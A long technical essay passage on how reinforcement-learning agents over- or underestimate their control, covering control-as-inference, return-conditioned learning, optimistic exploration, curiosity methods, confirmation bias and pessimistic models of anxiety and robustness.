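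Outcome control can also appear in an agent unintentionally, when designers treat decisions as a problem of inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews this approach, in which the agent supposes that everything will go well and works out which actions it would then most likely have taken.

To do this, the designer adds a marker to each step that shows whether the step was "optimal". The probability that it was is proportional to exp(r/t), where r is the reward and t is a temperature. A lower temperature makes high rewards count for more. If the agent assumes that every step is optimal and applies the ordinary rules of probability, the value of an action becomes

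$$Q(s,a) = r + t \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\exp\!\left(V(s')/t\right)\right]$$

The usual formula uses the plain average of V(s′) instead of the logarithm. The two formulas agree when an action can lead to only one state, because the logarithm and the exponential cancel. When an action can lead to several states, the best one can dominate the logarithm even if it is unlikely.

Broekens and Baarslag's gamble shows how large the difference can be. Option A is worth 0.2 at every temperature, because its payoff is certain. The value of option B depends on t:

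| Temperature t | Chance that B wins, assuming all goes well | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 10% | −0.10 |
| 1 | 23% | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.35 |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% | 0.80 |

At very high temperatures the agent values the gamble correctly, and at temperatures near zero it assumes it fully controls the outcome. It starts to prefer the gamble when the temperature t falls below about 0.29.

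Levine explains that the formula in effect lets the agent control the environment as well as its own actions, but subtracts a penalty for any departure from the true odds. At t = 0.2, for example, the agent reasons as if it could raise its chance of winning from 10% to 94%, which would make the gamble worth 0.74 on average. Subtracting the penalty of 0.39 for changing the odds leaves the 0.35 in the table.

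The inference is correct. If someone tries A and B equally often and marks each result as optimal with the probabilities for t = 0.2, 68% of the results marked optimal will come from B, so B is the more likely explanation of a success. The error is using that answer to decide what to do next, because the agent can choose B again but can't make the lucky outcome happen again.

The repair is to hold the dynamics fixed. The agent may still infer its own actions from the assumption of success, but it must keep the true starting state and the true transition probabilities. Levine shows that the value of an action then becomes

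$$Q(s,a) = r + \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\,V(s')\,]$$

This makes option B worth −0.1 at every temperature. The agent still chooses somewhat randomly, but at t = 0.2 it now takes the gamble 18% of the time instead of 68%.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same problem in a method that lets people specify a task by giving examples of the desired outcome. The paper describes the uncorrected method as optimistic about the dynamics and risk-seeking, and gives a version that handles chance properly.

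Ito and Kashima (2024) showed in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* that both versions belong to a family of methods ranging from risk-seeking to risk-averse. The repaired version is risk-neutral, and the unrepaired one is the limit at the risk-seeking end. When t is high, the unrepaired formula is roughly the average plus a bonus equal to the variance divided by 2t. Option B has a variance of 0.09, so its bonus at t = 1 is about 0.045.

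An agent that overestimates its control in this way therefore makes the same choices as one that knows the odds and likes risk, though their forecasts can differ. At t = 0.2, an agent that believed its inferred odds would expect to win 94% of its gambles, while the risk-loving agent would expect to win 10%. A designer might want the risk-loving agent, since a taste for risk can help with exploration, but the overconfident agent's predictions would be unreliable.

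### Learning from lucky winners

Agents that learn by imitating successful behaviour can make the same mistake. In return-conditioned learning, a model trains on records of past behaviour to predict which action someone took, given the situation and the total reward that followed. An operator then sets a high target for the total reward, and the model produces the kind of action that came before such totals in the records. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021.

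Suppose such a model is trained on records in which people chose A and B equally often. If the operator sets a target of 0.8, the model will always choose B, because every payoff of 0.8 in the records followed a choice of B, and it will lose 0.1 on average. If the target is "at least 0.2", all the records of A qualify but only a tenth of those of B, so the model will choose A 91% of the time and do better on average than it would with the higher target.

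*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrated the problem with a similar game. One action always gave a reward of 1, and two others were gambles that lost on average. The records came from 100,000 steps of random play. One gamble gave 1 about half the time but averaged −2.5. Among the records with a reward of 1, two thirds therefore came from the safe action and one third from this gamble. A model that copies these proportions gets −0.17 on average, whereas always choosing the safe action would give it 1.

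Collecting more records doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. Paster and colleagues confirmed this in a simplified version of the game 2048, where new tiles appear at random and the agent wins by making a 128 tile. The return-conditioned agent won about 57% of games at best, and it did no better with all 5 million frames of data than with 5% of them. Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the value of actions instead of imitating winners, won about 70%.

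### Separating luck from action

Paster and colleagues proved that a return-conditioned agent can reliably reach a target only if the target doesn't depend on luck. Their method, ESPER, first groups the records so that knowing a record's group doesn't help predict what the environment did next. It then labels each record with the average reward of its group and trains the agent on those labels. In the gamble, one group would contain all the records of A, labelled 0.2, and another those of B, labelled −0.1. No record would be labelled 0.8, so an operator could not ask for it.

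ESPER won about 81% of games of 2048 and always earned the full 1 point in the gambling game. But it needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the settings and how the records happen to be grouped.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, took a related approach. They give an example in which one action pays 100 with a probability of 1% and another always pays 10. The first is worth only 1 on average, but an agent that aims for the highest reward in its records will choose it. Their method attaches a summary z to each record, which describes what happened later. The summary may contain information about the agent's later actions, but it must satisfy two conditions:

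$$I(r;\,z \mid h, s, a) = 0 \qquad I(s';\,z \mid h, s, a) = 0$$

I is mutual information, the measure from the first section of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and h is everything that happened before the current state. The conditions mean that z must add no information about the reward or the next state once we know the history and the action. For example, z can be "the agent chose B" but not "the agent chose B and won", because the second reveals how the gamble turned out.

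To act, the agent samples many possible summaries, estimates the average reward for each and follows the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues proved that these estimates match the rewards the agent gets if the records reflect the true odds and the agent learns from them without error.

The first test in Dichotomy of Control uses two slot-machine arms. In one version, the better arm pays 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the choices in the training records. The worse arm pays 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Each arm then accounts for half of the recorded successes, so an agent that imitates successes will pick between them at random and win 50% of the time. The paper's own method learned from 1,000 records to win nearly as often as the better arm pays.

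The second test was a game in which the agent crosses a frozen lake and sometimes slips sideways. Dichotomy of Control had little advantage when the records came from fairly skilled play. When they came from very poor play, it still performed reasonably well, while the Decision Transformer did hardly better than an agent that copied the records. Like other methods of this kind, though, Dichotomy of Control can't combine the good parts of several mediocre records into one good plan.

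Yang and colleagues also criticise ESPER for labelling groups by their average reward, because two very different strategies can have the same average. An agent that aims for that average may then mix the two. Suppose one driver passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, equally quickly. An agent that learns to match their speed could switch from one route to the other halfway.

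### Does the problem persist?

Research from 2025 and 2026 still treats the confusion of luck with control as unsolved in general. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that in games against an opponent, a high score in the records may only mean the opponent played badly. A 2024 method tried to correct for this by training the agent on the worst result an opponent could force. But its estimate of that result is accurate only in games without chance, so it can fail in games with dice or shuffled cards.

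*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) argues more broadly that many methods for deciding which of an agent's actions deserve credit for a reward still confuse the agent's influence with randomness in the environment. It defines luck as the value of the state the agent reached minus the average value of the states its action could have led to. In Broekens and Baarslag's gamble, luck is 0.9 for a win and −0.1 for a loss. These values average out to zero over many gambles, but not for an agent that learns only from wins.

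*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives the most precise account. Russo studied agents that imitate every record ending in success, where success is either yes or no. An agent that does this exactly never becomes worse than the behaviour it started from, even when outcomes depend heavily on chance. In the example with two arms, the recorded players won 18% of the time, so the agent's 50% is a large improvement, though well short of the possible 90%.

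How much the agent improves depends on a quantity that Russo calls action-influence, which is closely related to ΔP. If the records contain two actions equally often, with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

$$\text{action-influence} = \left(\frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_1 + p_2}\right)^2$$

When there is only one decision to make, imitation raises the success rate by a proportion exactly equal to the action-influence. If the actions make no difference, ΔP is zero and the agent's behaviour doesn't change, because both actions succeed by luck equally often. If they succeed 50.5% and 49.5% of the time, the action-influence is 0.0001, and the success rate rises from 50% to only 50.005%. An agent with little control therefore learns very slowly, but it doesn't learn to gamble.

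The danger comes from using a threshold to turn a varied reward into success or failure. In one of Russo's examples, an agent chooses among 100 arms that give rewards between 0 and 1. One arm reliably gives about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but often give close to 0 or 1. If success means passing a moderately high threshold, the agent learns to prefer the reliable arm. But if the threshold is too high, only the volatile arms pass it with any frequency, so the agent learns to prefer them and does worse than when it chose at random.

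Russo also describes a safe conversion, which rescales all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and then labels each record a success with a probability equal to its rescaled reward. In the gamble, each record of A would then have a 40% chance of counting as a success. B would succeed 10% of the time, because all of its wins and none of its losses would count. An agent that imitated these successes would choose A 80% of the time, whereas it would never choose A if success meant a payoff above 0.2.

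Developers of language models use the same technique when they collect a model's answers, keep the good ones and train the model to imitate them. Russo points out that chance plays no part in how a text grows, since each new word is added to the words before it. A model that repeats the choices behind a good answer will therefore get the same answer. This no longer holds when the next step depends on something outside the model. Paster and colleagues count conversation as a task that involves chance, because the model can't determine what the other person will say. If a salesperson's best transcripts come mostly from customers who had already decided to buy, a model that imitates those transcripts may learn a risky pitch that worked only because of those customers.

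## Can overestimated control help an agent explore?

An agent that underestimates its control may never try a venture, and so never find out that it was wrong. One remedy is to make it err in the other direction. Under optimism in the face of uncertainty, an agent assumes that any option it has rarely tried is as good as the evidence allows. It then tries the option and either gets a good result or learns that its estimate was too high.

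Suppose an agent estimates the venture's chance of success by adding 1/√n to the success rate it has seen, where n is the number of attempts so far. A success earns 4 points and the safe option earns 1, so the agent will keep trying while its estimate is above 0.25. If it has no control, and its record matches the true success rate of 0.2, it will give up after about 400 attempts, with 80 points fewer than it would have earned by playing safe. But an agent whose true k is 0.5 and that never tries the venture misses out on as many points in fewer than 60 rounds, and its loss keeps growing.

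UCRL, an algorithm from 2010, applies the principle of optimism to transition probabilities. As *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it, the agent starts each episode (one run through the task) by finding the sets of transition probabilities consistent with its data. It picks the set that would let it get the most reward and follows the best policy for that set. Transition probabilities describe what actions do, so this optimism can make an agent overestimate its control.

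### Pretending to steer

Searching through every plausible set is practical only in small problems. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, introduced a shortcut called H-UCRL, where the H stands for "hallucinated". Their agent learns a model that predicts the next state and gives a margin of error. It then plans as if it had extra controls that could move the result anywhere within that margin:

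$$s' = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,h, \qquad -1 \le h \le 1$$

Here μ is the predicted next state, σ is the model's uncertainty about the prediction, and β sets the width of the margin. The agent chooses the hallucinated control h to get the outcome it prefers within that margin. For example, if the model predicts that a push will move a cart 3 metres, with σ = 0.5 and β = 2, the agent plans as if it could pick any distance from 2 to 4 metres. Once more data has reduced σ to 0.05, that range shrinks to between 2.9 and 3.1 metres.

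The agent needs one imaginary control for each number that describes the state. Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, has 17 such numbers and 6 real controls, so the agent plans with 23 controls but sends only the 6 real ones to the robot. The advantage is that ordinary planning software can solve this larger problem.

H-UCRL guarantees that regret, the total reward an agent misses by not following the best policy from the start, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average shortfall per episode therefore approaches zero. If regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, for instance, the average shortfall after 10,000 episodes is a tenth of what it was after 100.

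This guarantee concerns the long run, and the bound can grow exponentially with episode length. It also assumes that the true dynamics stay within the model's margins and that the environment resets to the same starting state after every episode. Curi and colleagues proved that regret grows this slowly for Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. Most of their experiments instead used groups of five neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

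The experiments compared H-UCRL with a greedy agent, which plans for the best average result, and with Thompson sampling, which picks one plausible model at random and plans as if it were true. One task was to swing a pendulum upright. The agents got a reward only when the pendulum was near the top, and some versions of the task penalized them for applying force. With no penalty, all three methods succeeded. With a penalty of 0.1, the greedy agent succeeded only sometimes, and with a penalty of 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded. The others had no good reason to expect that the reward would outweigh the penalty for swinging the pendulum, so they left it hanging. From the first episode, H-UCRL had a plan for reaching the top, and as it learned, the real pendulum's movements came to match its plans.

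The results were similar for a pole on a moving cart. With the highest penalty, H-UCRL found the manoeuvre after five episodes, while Thompson sampling found it in only one run, after 35 episodes. H-UCRL also learned faster in Half-Cheetah, even without a penalty. But it had no advantage in two robot-arm tasks where the reward rose steadily as the arm got closer to success. When Curi and colleagues changed one of these so that the arm earned a reward only near its target, H-UCRL did better again. Pretended control therefore seems most useful when an agent is penalised for exploring before it sees any reward.

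### Ignorance and randomness

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes two reasons an agent may fail to predict a result. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more experience can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, so more data can't reduce it. An H-UCRL agent plans as if it could control only the epistemic uncertainty, and it averages over the randomness as an accurate agent would.

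The gamblers in Broekens and Baarslag's maze acted as if they controlled the randomness itself, so no number of losses could make them abandon option B. B is better than the safe option only if it wins more than 40% of the time. An optimistic agent that adds 1/√n to its observed win rate, where n is the number of times it has tried B, will therefore give up on B after about a dozen tries if that observed rate matches the true rate of 10%.

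H-UCRL could fail in the same way if its model treated randomness as uncertainty that more data would remove. The margin of error would then stop shrinking, and the agent would keep planning as if it could choose random outcomes. Curi and colleagues note that one common type of model, a group of networks that each predict a single result, doesn't represent randomness correctly.

### Curiosity about what the agent can change

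Designers can also make an agent explore by rewarding it for encountering things it can't predict. The usual objection is that such an agent would watch television static forever. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), a novelty-seeking agent did spend two to four times as long in a room with random noise as a goal-pursuing agent. But the noise lowered the success rate by only about 11% for the novelty-seeking agent and 8% for the other.

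An agent can ignore the static if it learns what it controls. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict which action the agent had taken between two successive images. Static doesn't help with this prediction, so training doesn't push the network to represent it. The agent earned a reward when it failed to predict the features that the network did represent. In a 3D maze with 40% of each image replaced by white noise, the agent still achieved a perfect score, while a version that tried to predict every pixel struggled.

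This protection fails if the agent can change the channel itself. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested agents in a maze with a television and gave them an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The agent controls whether the picture changes but not which picture appears. A reward for surprising effects of its own actions treats both as things it could learn to predict.

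Newer exploration methods still have this problem. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) added action-dependent noise to three tasks in small grid worlds, and the success of Pathak and colleagues' method and four others fell almost to zero. The two methods that still worked train several models and reward the agent for going where the models disagree. The models' predictions differ for a door the agent has never opened, but after enough coin tosses they all predict a 50% chance of heads, and the reward disappears. H-UCRL can use the same kind of disagreement to set its margin of error.

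Predicting actions can also make an agent miss effects that it does control. When it pushes a box to the left, its own movement is enough to show which action it took, so the network can ignore the box. Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I Do That?*, tried to solve this with their Controlled Effect Network, which compares what happened with what normally would have happened:

controlled effect = observed change − average change across all available actions

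One branch of the network predicts changes from the current image alone. The other also receives the action and predicts the rest of the change, much as the actor model of Ligneul and colleagues adds the action to the spectator model's inputs. If one action in four moves the box by one square, the first branch should predict the average change, a quarter of a square, and the second should predict the other three quarters when the agent pushes the box.

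Corcoll and colleagues tested whether the Controlled Effect Network's internal features revealed when the agent and the boxes had moved. Its accuracy scores were 0.97 out of 1 for the agent and 0.95 for the boxes, compared with 0.56 and 0.77 for a network that predicted actions. The two networks scored almost the same for buttons and the distant lights they switched on. When the researchers used each network to reward exploration, the agent with the Controlled Effect Network quickly learned to move boxes to their places, while the other agent learned to place only one. But the Controlled Effect Network needs data from varied actions, ideally random ones.

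### Learning more from one's own successes

So far, the useful kind of overestimated control has been temporary. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, make a case for one that lasts. Their simulated agents chose repeatedly between two options that each paid either 1 or 0, and saw what both had paid. After each result R, an agent updated its estimate V of each option:

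$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(R - V)$$

The biased agents used a larger α when the result supported their choice, either because the chosen option did better than expected or because the rejected one did worse. Let b be the larger α divided by the smaller. If an agent always chooses an option that pays with probability p, its estimate of that option will settle around

$$\frac{bp}{bp + 1 - p}$$

Suppose the better option gives a reward 65% of the time and the worse one 35%, and the two values of α are 0.35 and 0.15. The agent will rate the options at about 0.81 and 0.19. It believes choosing the better option raises its chance of a reward by 62 percentage points, when the true figure is 30.

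This exaggeration helps an agent whose choices are noisy. If the agent picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(V/0.3), where V is the option's estimated value, it chooses the better option 73% of the time when its estimates are accurate, at 0.65 and 0.35. With the exaggerated estimates of 0.8 and 0.2, it does so 88% of the time.

Over 1,024 choices, the biased agents earned between 1.6% and 5.5% more than agents that correctly averaged all past results, and the gain was larger when choices were noisier. Without noise, the accurate agents earned about 0.2% more. Lefebvre and colleagues used the best bias for each level of noise, so an agent with any other bias would gain less.

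Too much bias can lock in a false belief that the worse option is better. For an agent that always takes the option it rates higher, this becomes possible when b exceeds

$$\sqrt{\frac{1/p_- - 1}{1/p_+ - 1}}$$

where p₊ and p₋ are the chances that the better and worse options pay. The limit is 9 if these chances are 90% and 10%, but only 1.86 if they are 65% and 35%.

If the options are equally good, the limit is 1, so any bias creates an illusion of control. With the same two values of α and two options that each give a reward half the time, the agent will rate its favourite at 0.7 and the other at 0.3. This doesn't reduce its reward while those are its only options. But if it is also offered a certain 0.6, it will choose its favourite instead, which is worth only 0.5.

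People seem to learn in this biased way when they choose freely. Four experiments in *choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* found the bias for free choices but not for forced ones. It is less clear that the bias helps people outside the laboratory, where they rarely see what the rejected option would have given them. Lefebvre and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when an agent sees only the outcome of the option it chose, learning more from good results helps with some reward probabilities and hurts with others. More data also doesn't remove this bias, so it is harder to justify than H-UCRL's pretended control.

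### Mistakes that can't be undone

An optimistic agent can correct its overestimate only if it survives testing it. The optimist in Broekens and Baarslag's gamble needed about a dozen tries to give up on option B. If each loss also had a one-in-ten chance of destroying the agent, it would have a 68% chance of being destroyed during those tries. H-UCRL's guarantee avoids this problem by assuming that every episode ends with a reset.

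In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that explore without resets and are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. Unless some course of action brings almost the maximum reward forever, such an agent can never rule out that something else would be better, so it has to keep trying everything. If it keeps having opportunities to destroy itself, each with at least some fixed chance of success, it eventually will. Otherwise, it must lose the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation.

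*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes a similar point about traps. An agent of this kind has to explore them because they might contain treasure. Once it is stuck in one, it counts as acting optimally because its remaining actions are all equally good.

These results apply to an extremely demanding guarantee, and a designer can avoid them by accepting that the agent will miss some opportunities. A weaker safeguard is to limit the damage. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) gives an optimistic method with bounds on both regret and the total amount by which the agent violates a constraint. The agent can still violate the constraint while it learns, so the method is little help if a single violation is fatal.

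Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its actions when it needs to explore. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to the mentor. Mentee can learn without overestimating its own control, but its safety while exploring depends on the mentor's judgement.

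## What does a learning agent do when it underestimates its control?

Agents that underestimate their control tend to attempt too little. This can happen even when an agent knows exactly how the world works, if it doesn't trust itself to act well later. In *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) built this doubt into simulated agents as a possible explanation of anxiety disorders.

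Zorowitz and colleagues replaced the "max" in the Bellman equation, which stands for flawless later choices, with a mixture of the best and the worst action. They used a rule that Gaskett had proposed in 2003:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,w \max_{a'} Q(s',a') + (1-w) \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

Here w is the agent's confidence in its own later choices. With w = 1 this is the ordinary equation. With w = 0.9 the agent values each later state as if it had a 10% chance of taking the worst possible action there. The agent is wrong about this, because it always takes the action it values most.

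### How fear spreads

Suppose a doorway leads to a room with a hazard worth −10 points, which anyone who enters can always avoid. An accurate agent values the doorway at 0, so it will go through to do an errand worth 0.5. An agent that underestimates its control, with w = 0.9 and γ = 1, values the doorway at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −1. The 0.5 from the errand doesn't make up for that, so the agent stays outside.

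The fear can also reach places further away. Imagine a corridor that leads to the hazard, where the agent can turn back safely at every point. If n choices remain before the hazard, the agent values its position at −10(1 − w)ⁿ:

| Choices left before the hazard | w = 1 | w = 0.9 | w = 0.5 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −5 | −10 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.1 | −2.5 | −10 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.01 | −1.25 | −10 |
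| 4 | 0 | −0.001 | −0.63 | −10 |

With w = 0.5, the agent would refuse the errand even if it were four choices away from the hazard. With w = 0, the agent expects to walk all the way to the hazard, so being farther away does not lower the risk it perceives.

Zorowitz and colleagues found the same pattern in an open grid with one square worth 10 and another worth −10. With w = 1, every square except the harmful one had a positive value, including those beside it. The chance of reward raised the value of earlier squares, and the danger didn't lower it because the agent could avoid the harmful square. Similarly, a pedestrian who will obey the traffic lights gains little safety by staying indoors. With w = 0.5, negative values spread out from the harmful square, and with w = 0 they spread further and the agent took a longer detour.

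An agent could develop much the same fears if it trusted itself to act well but expected its actions to fail. The error would then be in the transition probabilities instead of the "max". The two beliefs lead to similar behaviour, but Zorowitz and colleagues point out that they may call for different therapy. A therapist might need to teach a patient either that she can cope or that coping works.

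### Why the fear can outlast the belief

An agent that recalculates every value before it acts would lose its fear as soon as w returned to 1. But many agents, including Q-learning agents, store each action's value and update it only when they take that action.

Suppose therapy raises w to 1 in the agent that refused the errand. Its stored value for going through the doorway is still −0.5 (the errand's 0.5 minus 1), although the true value is now 0.5. If each visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the agent has to go through seven times before the stored value rises above 0, the value of staying outside. Until then, it has no reason to go through. It also has to correct the stored value of every other place the fear has spread to. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why anxiety so often returns after treatment.

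Avoidance therefore preserves the fear, much as inaction preserves helplessness. But *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* argues that avoidance can't explain how such a fear grew.

The pessimistic rule offers one explanation of how passivity grows. In a simulation with w = 0.6, each round of learning spread negative value to neighbouring squares, until the agent expected no reward anywhere and stopped moving. Zorowitz and colleagues compare this progression to the way anxiety often comes before depression. The agent's passivity resembles learned helplessness, but it had full control throughout.

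### Balloons, predators and decision trees

In the balloon task, a common test of risk-taking, people earn money each time they pump a virtual balloon, and lose that money if it bursts before they cash out. Zorowitz and colleagues cite two studies in which more anxious people pumped less. In their own simulations, agents cashed out earlier with w = 0.6 than with w = 1, and earlier still with w = 0.2.

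To see why, suppose each of the first ten pumps of a balloon always earns 1 point and the eleventh always bursts it, losing all 10. An agent with w = 1 pumps ten times and cashes out. An agent with w = 0.6 also knows when the balloon will burst, but expects that after ten pumps it would pump again 40% of the time. It therefore values that position at −4, which outweighs the point it would earn by getting there. By the same reasoning, it values the position after nine pumps at −1.2, so it stops at eight. An agent with w = 0.2 stops at six.

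The best evidence that this happens in people comes from Fung and colleagues (2019), who had people gather points while a virtual predator approached. More anxious people fled earlier from slow predators, but not from fast ones. Fast predators attack at once, so anxious people have no later escape decision to distrust. If they had simply been more afraid of being caught, they should have fled earlier from both.

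The pessimistic rule fits another predator task less well. People took longer to collect tokens beside a sleeping predator when they had more to lose, especially if they were anxious. The rule makes collecting a token less attractive, but it doesn't predict how long people will take. To explain the delay, Zorowitz and colleagues had to also assume that people act more slowly when an action is worth less relative to the alternative.

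The rule also gives a new explanation of why people in decision-tree experiments tend to reject a path that starts with a big loss, even if a bigger gain follows. The usual explanation, called aversive pruning, is that they stop thinking about a path once they see the loss. A pessimistic agent instead considers the whole path, but doubts that it will make the choice that recovers the loss.

Suppose a path first loses the agent 70 points and then offers a choice between gaining 140 and losing 20. The alternative is worth 0. The path is really worth 70, but with w = 0.5 the agent values it at −70 + 70 − 10 = −10 and rejects it. If the gain rises to 200, the agent values the path at 20 and accepts it. Someone who pruned the path would still reject it, because she would never look at the gain. Zorowitz and colleagues proposed a test of this kind. The link with anxiety is uncertain, since one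 study found that pruning was related to symptoms of depression and another found that it was related to symptoms of anxiety.

### Do anxious people distrust their later choices?

The simulations reproduce the direction of these effects, but Zorowitz and colleagues set the values of w instead of estimating them from people's choices. Other theories predict much of the same behaviour.

One alternative is that punishment matters more to anxious people. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* reports an online experiment with 372 people and a replication with 627. Those who became more anxious during the task avoided options associated with punishment, even when this reduced their total reward. The best explanation was that they were more sensitive to punishment relative to reward. Choices in this task didn't affect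 later ones, so doubts about later choices can't explain the result. The result shows that anxious people can be too cautious for another reason, which might also contribute to their caution in the balloon task. It doesn't refute the pessimistic rule, which applies only when later choices matter.

Cautious people may also give more weight to the worst outcomes. *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* models the balloon task with conditional value at risk, the average result in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. An agent that maximises this average will stop pumping early if it doesn't know when the balloon will burst, even if it trusts itself completely.

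The balloon that always bursts on the eleventh pump could distinguish these theories. Someone who hates losses or worries about the worst case can pump ten times without risk if she trusts herself to stop, so only someone who distrusts her later choices has a reason to stop at eight.

In *Self-Efficacy Effects on Symptom Experiences in Daily Life and Early Treatment Success*, anxiety patients who began with more confidence in their ability to cope were less likely to avoid things in daily life (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.84). This correlation fits the idea that self-doubt leads to avoidance, but patients who avoid a lot may also lose confidence because of it.

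### When doubt is justified

Whether w = 0.9 is a mistake depends on how often the agent really loses control. If a fault makes it take the worst possible action on one visit in ten, then it does lose 1 point on average by going through the doorway, and it is right to refuse the errand.

Engineers use the same rule for this reason. In *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) replaced 1 − w with the probability that an attacker takes control at the next step. This let their agents prepare for attacks without ever experiencing one. In one task, two agents jointly steered a robot across a grid with puddles. They lost 1 point for each move and 100 points for stepping into a puddle, which also sent the robot back to the start.

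Ordinary Q-learning found a six-move route. With an assumed attack probability of 1%, the robot still took six moves but stayed further from the puddles. At 10%, it took a safer eight-move route. The two extra moves are worth it if they reduce the chance of stepping into a puddle by more than about two percentage points.

Klima and colleagues trained agents without attacks and then tested them with attacks on between 0.1% and 20% of steps. In the puddle task, the pessimistic version of Q-learning did best over the whole range. Its advantage was smaller in cliff walking, where there are few safe routes. The estimate of the risk didn't have to be exact. Agents trained with an assumed 10% chance of attack still did better than the ordinary methods in most cases when the true chance was between 2.5% and 20%.

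Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, studied simulated robots with two kinds of imperfect control. In one, an adversary sometimes replaces the robot's action with the worst one, like a sudden push. In the other, the adversary always adds a limited disturbance to the action, like extra weight. They proved that preparing for the first kind is equivalent to preparing for the worst transition probabilities in a particular set, so the agent can plan the same way whether it attributes the problem to its own actions or to the environment.

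Robots trained in this way coped better with pushes and changes in weight, and they also performed better when nothing disturbed them. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary stops a robot from fitting its behaviour too closely to the details of its training. An agent can therefore benefit from training that understates its control, even if it will have full control later.

Loss of control is common outside simulations. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives the examples of a robot with a failing motor and a patient who forgets her medication or takes too much. The paper presents an algorithm that learns to allow for such failures from nearly the least data possible. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) still describes trained agents as vulnerable to disturbed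 actions, especially in complex settings such as robotic control.

Pessimism makes agents explore less, but they can offset this by being optimistic about something else. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that assumes an adversary will do as much harm as it can, but is optimistic about what it hasn't yet learned. When the agent shared control of a robot with the adversary, it matched or outperformed earlier methods, both on average and in the worst case.

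Cohen (2020) instead used a pessimistic agent. Like Mentee, it can hand decisions to a mentor, and it has similar long-run guarantees. Under certain assumptions, if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that hasn't happened before.

### Agents stuck in a trap

An agent can also become passive through ordinary learning, without a pessimistic rule, if it is punished enough. *The Agency Circuit* (Shahid, 2026) tested this in a 20 × 20 grid with a goal worth 10 points. Every action inside a 5 × 5 trap zone at the centre brought a penalty. The agents had up to 500 steps to reach the goal.

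A standard deep Q-learning agent almost never succeeded, with or without the curiosity reward that Pathak and colleagues designed. Once inside the trap, both versions stayed there for nearly the whole episode. Curiosity didn't help because the trap was perfectly predictable, so the reward for exploring it soon disappeared.

Shahid's own agent had an extra network that produced a "helplessness" score from its last 50 steps. When the score passed 0.8 inside the trap, the system overrode the agent and made it move up, down, left or right at random. The system then waited at least ten steps before it could override the agent again. The agent learned to escape and usually reached the goal. Without further training, it also escaped from a trap where 90% of moves failed and from one that sent it back to the start.

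The forced moves resemble the way researchers dragged helpless dogs across the barrier, and Shahid argues that they restore the agent's belief that its actions have effects. The design gives little support to this interpretation, because the helplessness score predicts how much punishment is coming over the next 20 steps, not whether the agent's actions matter. An agent with complete control on a painful but worthwhile route would also get a high score. In the original trap, the agent did control where it went, because its moves worked normally.

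The agent's "control" score is no better a measure. Shahid trained it to rise towards 1 after any forced move, whatever the move achieved, so it would rise in the trap where 90% of moves fail just as it would where every move works.

The designer also gives the system the trap's location, which the ordinary agents don't get, and the system forces moves only there. It would be fairer to compare Shahid's agent with one that makes the same random moves inside the trap but has no helplessness score. The ordinary agents already made at least one move in ten at random during training, and the system forces at most one in eleven, so it's unclear why the forced moves helped so much. Their timing may matter, since the agent did worse when the threshold for helplessness was very low or very high.

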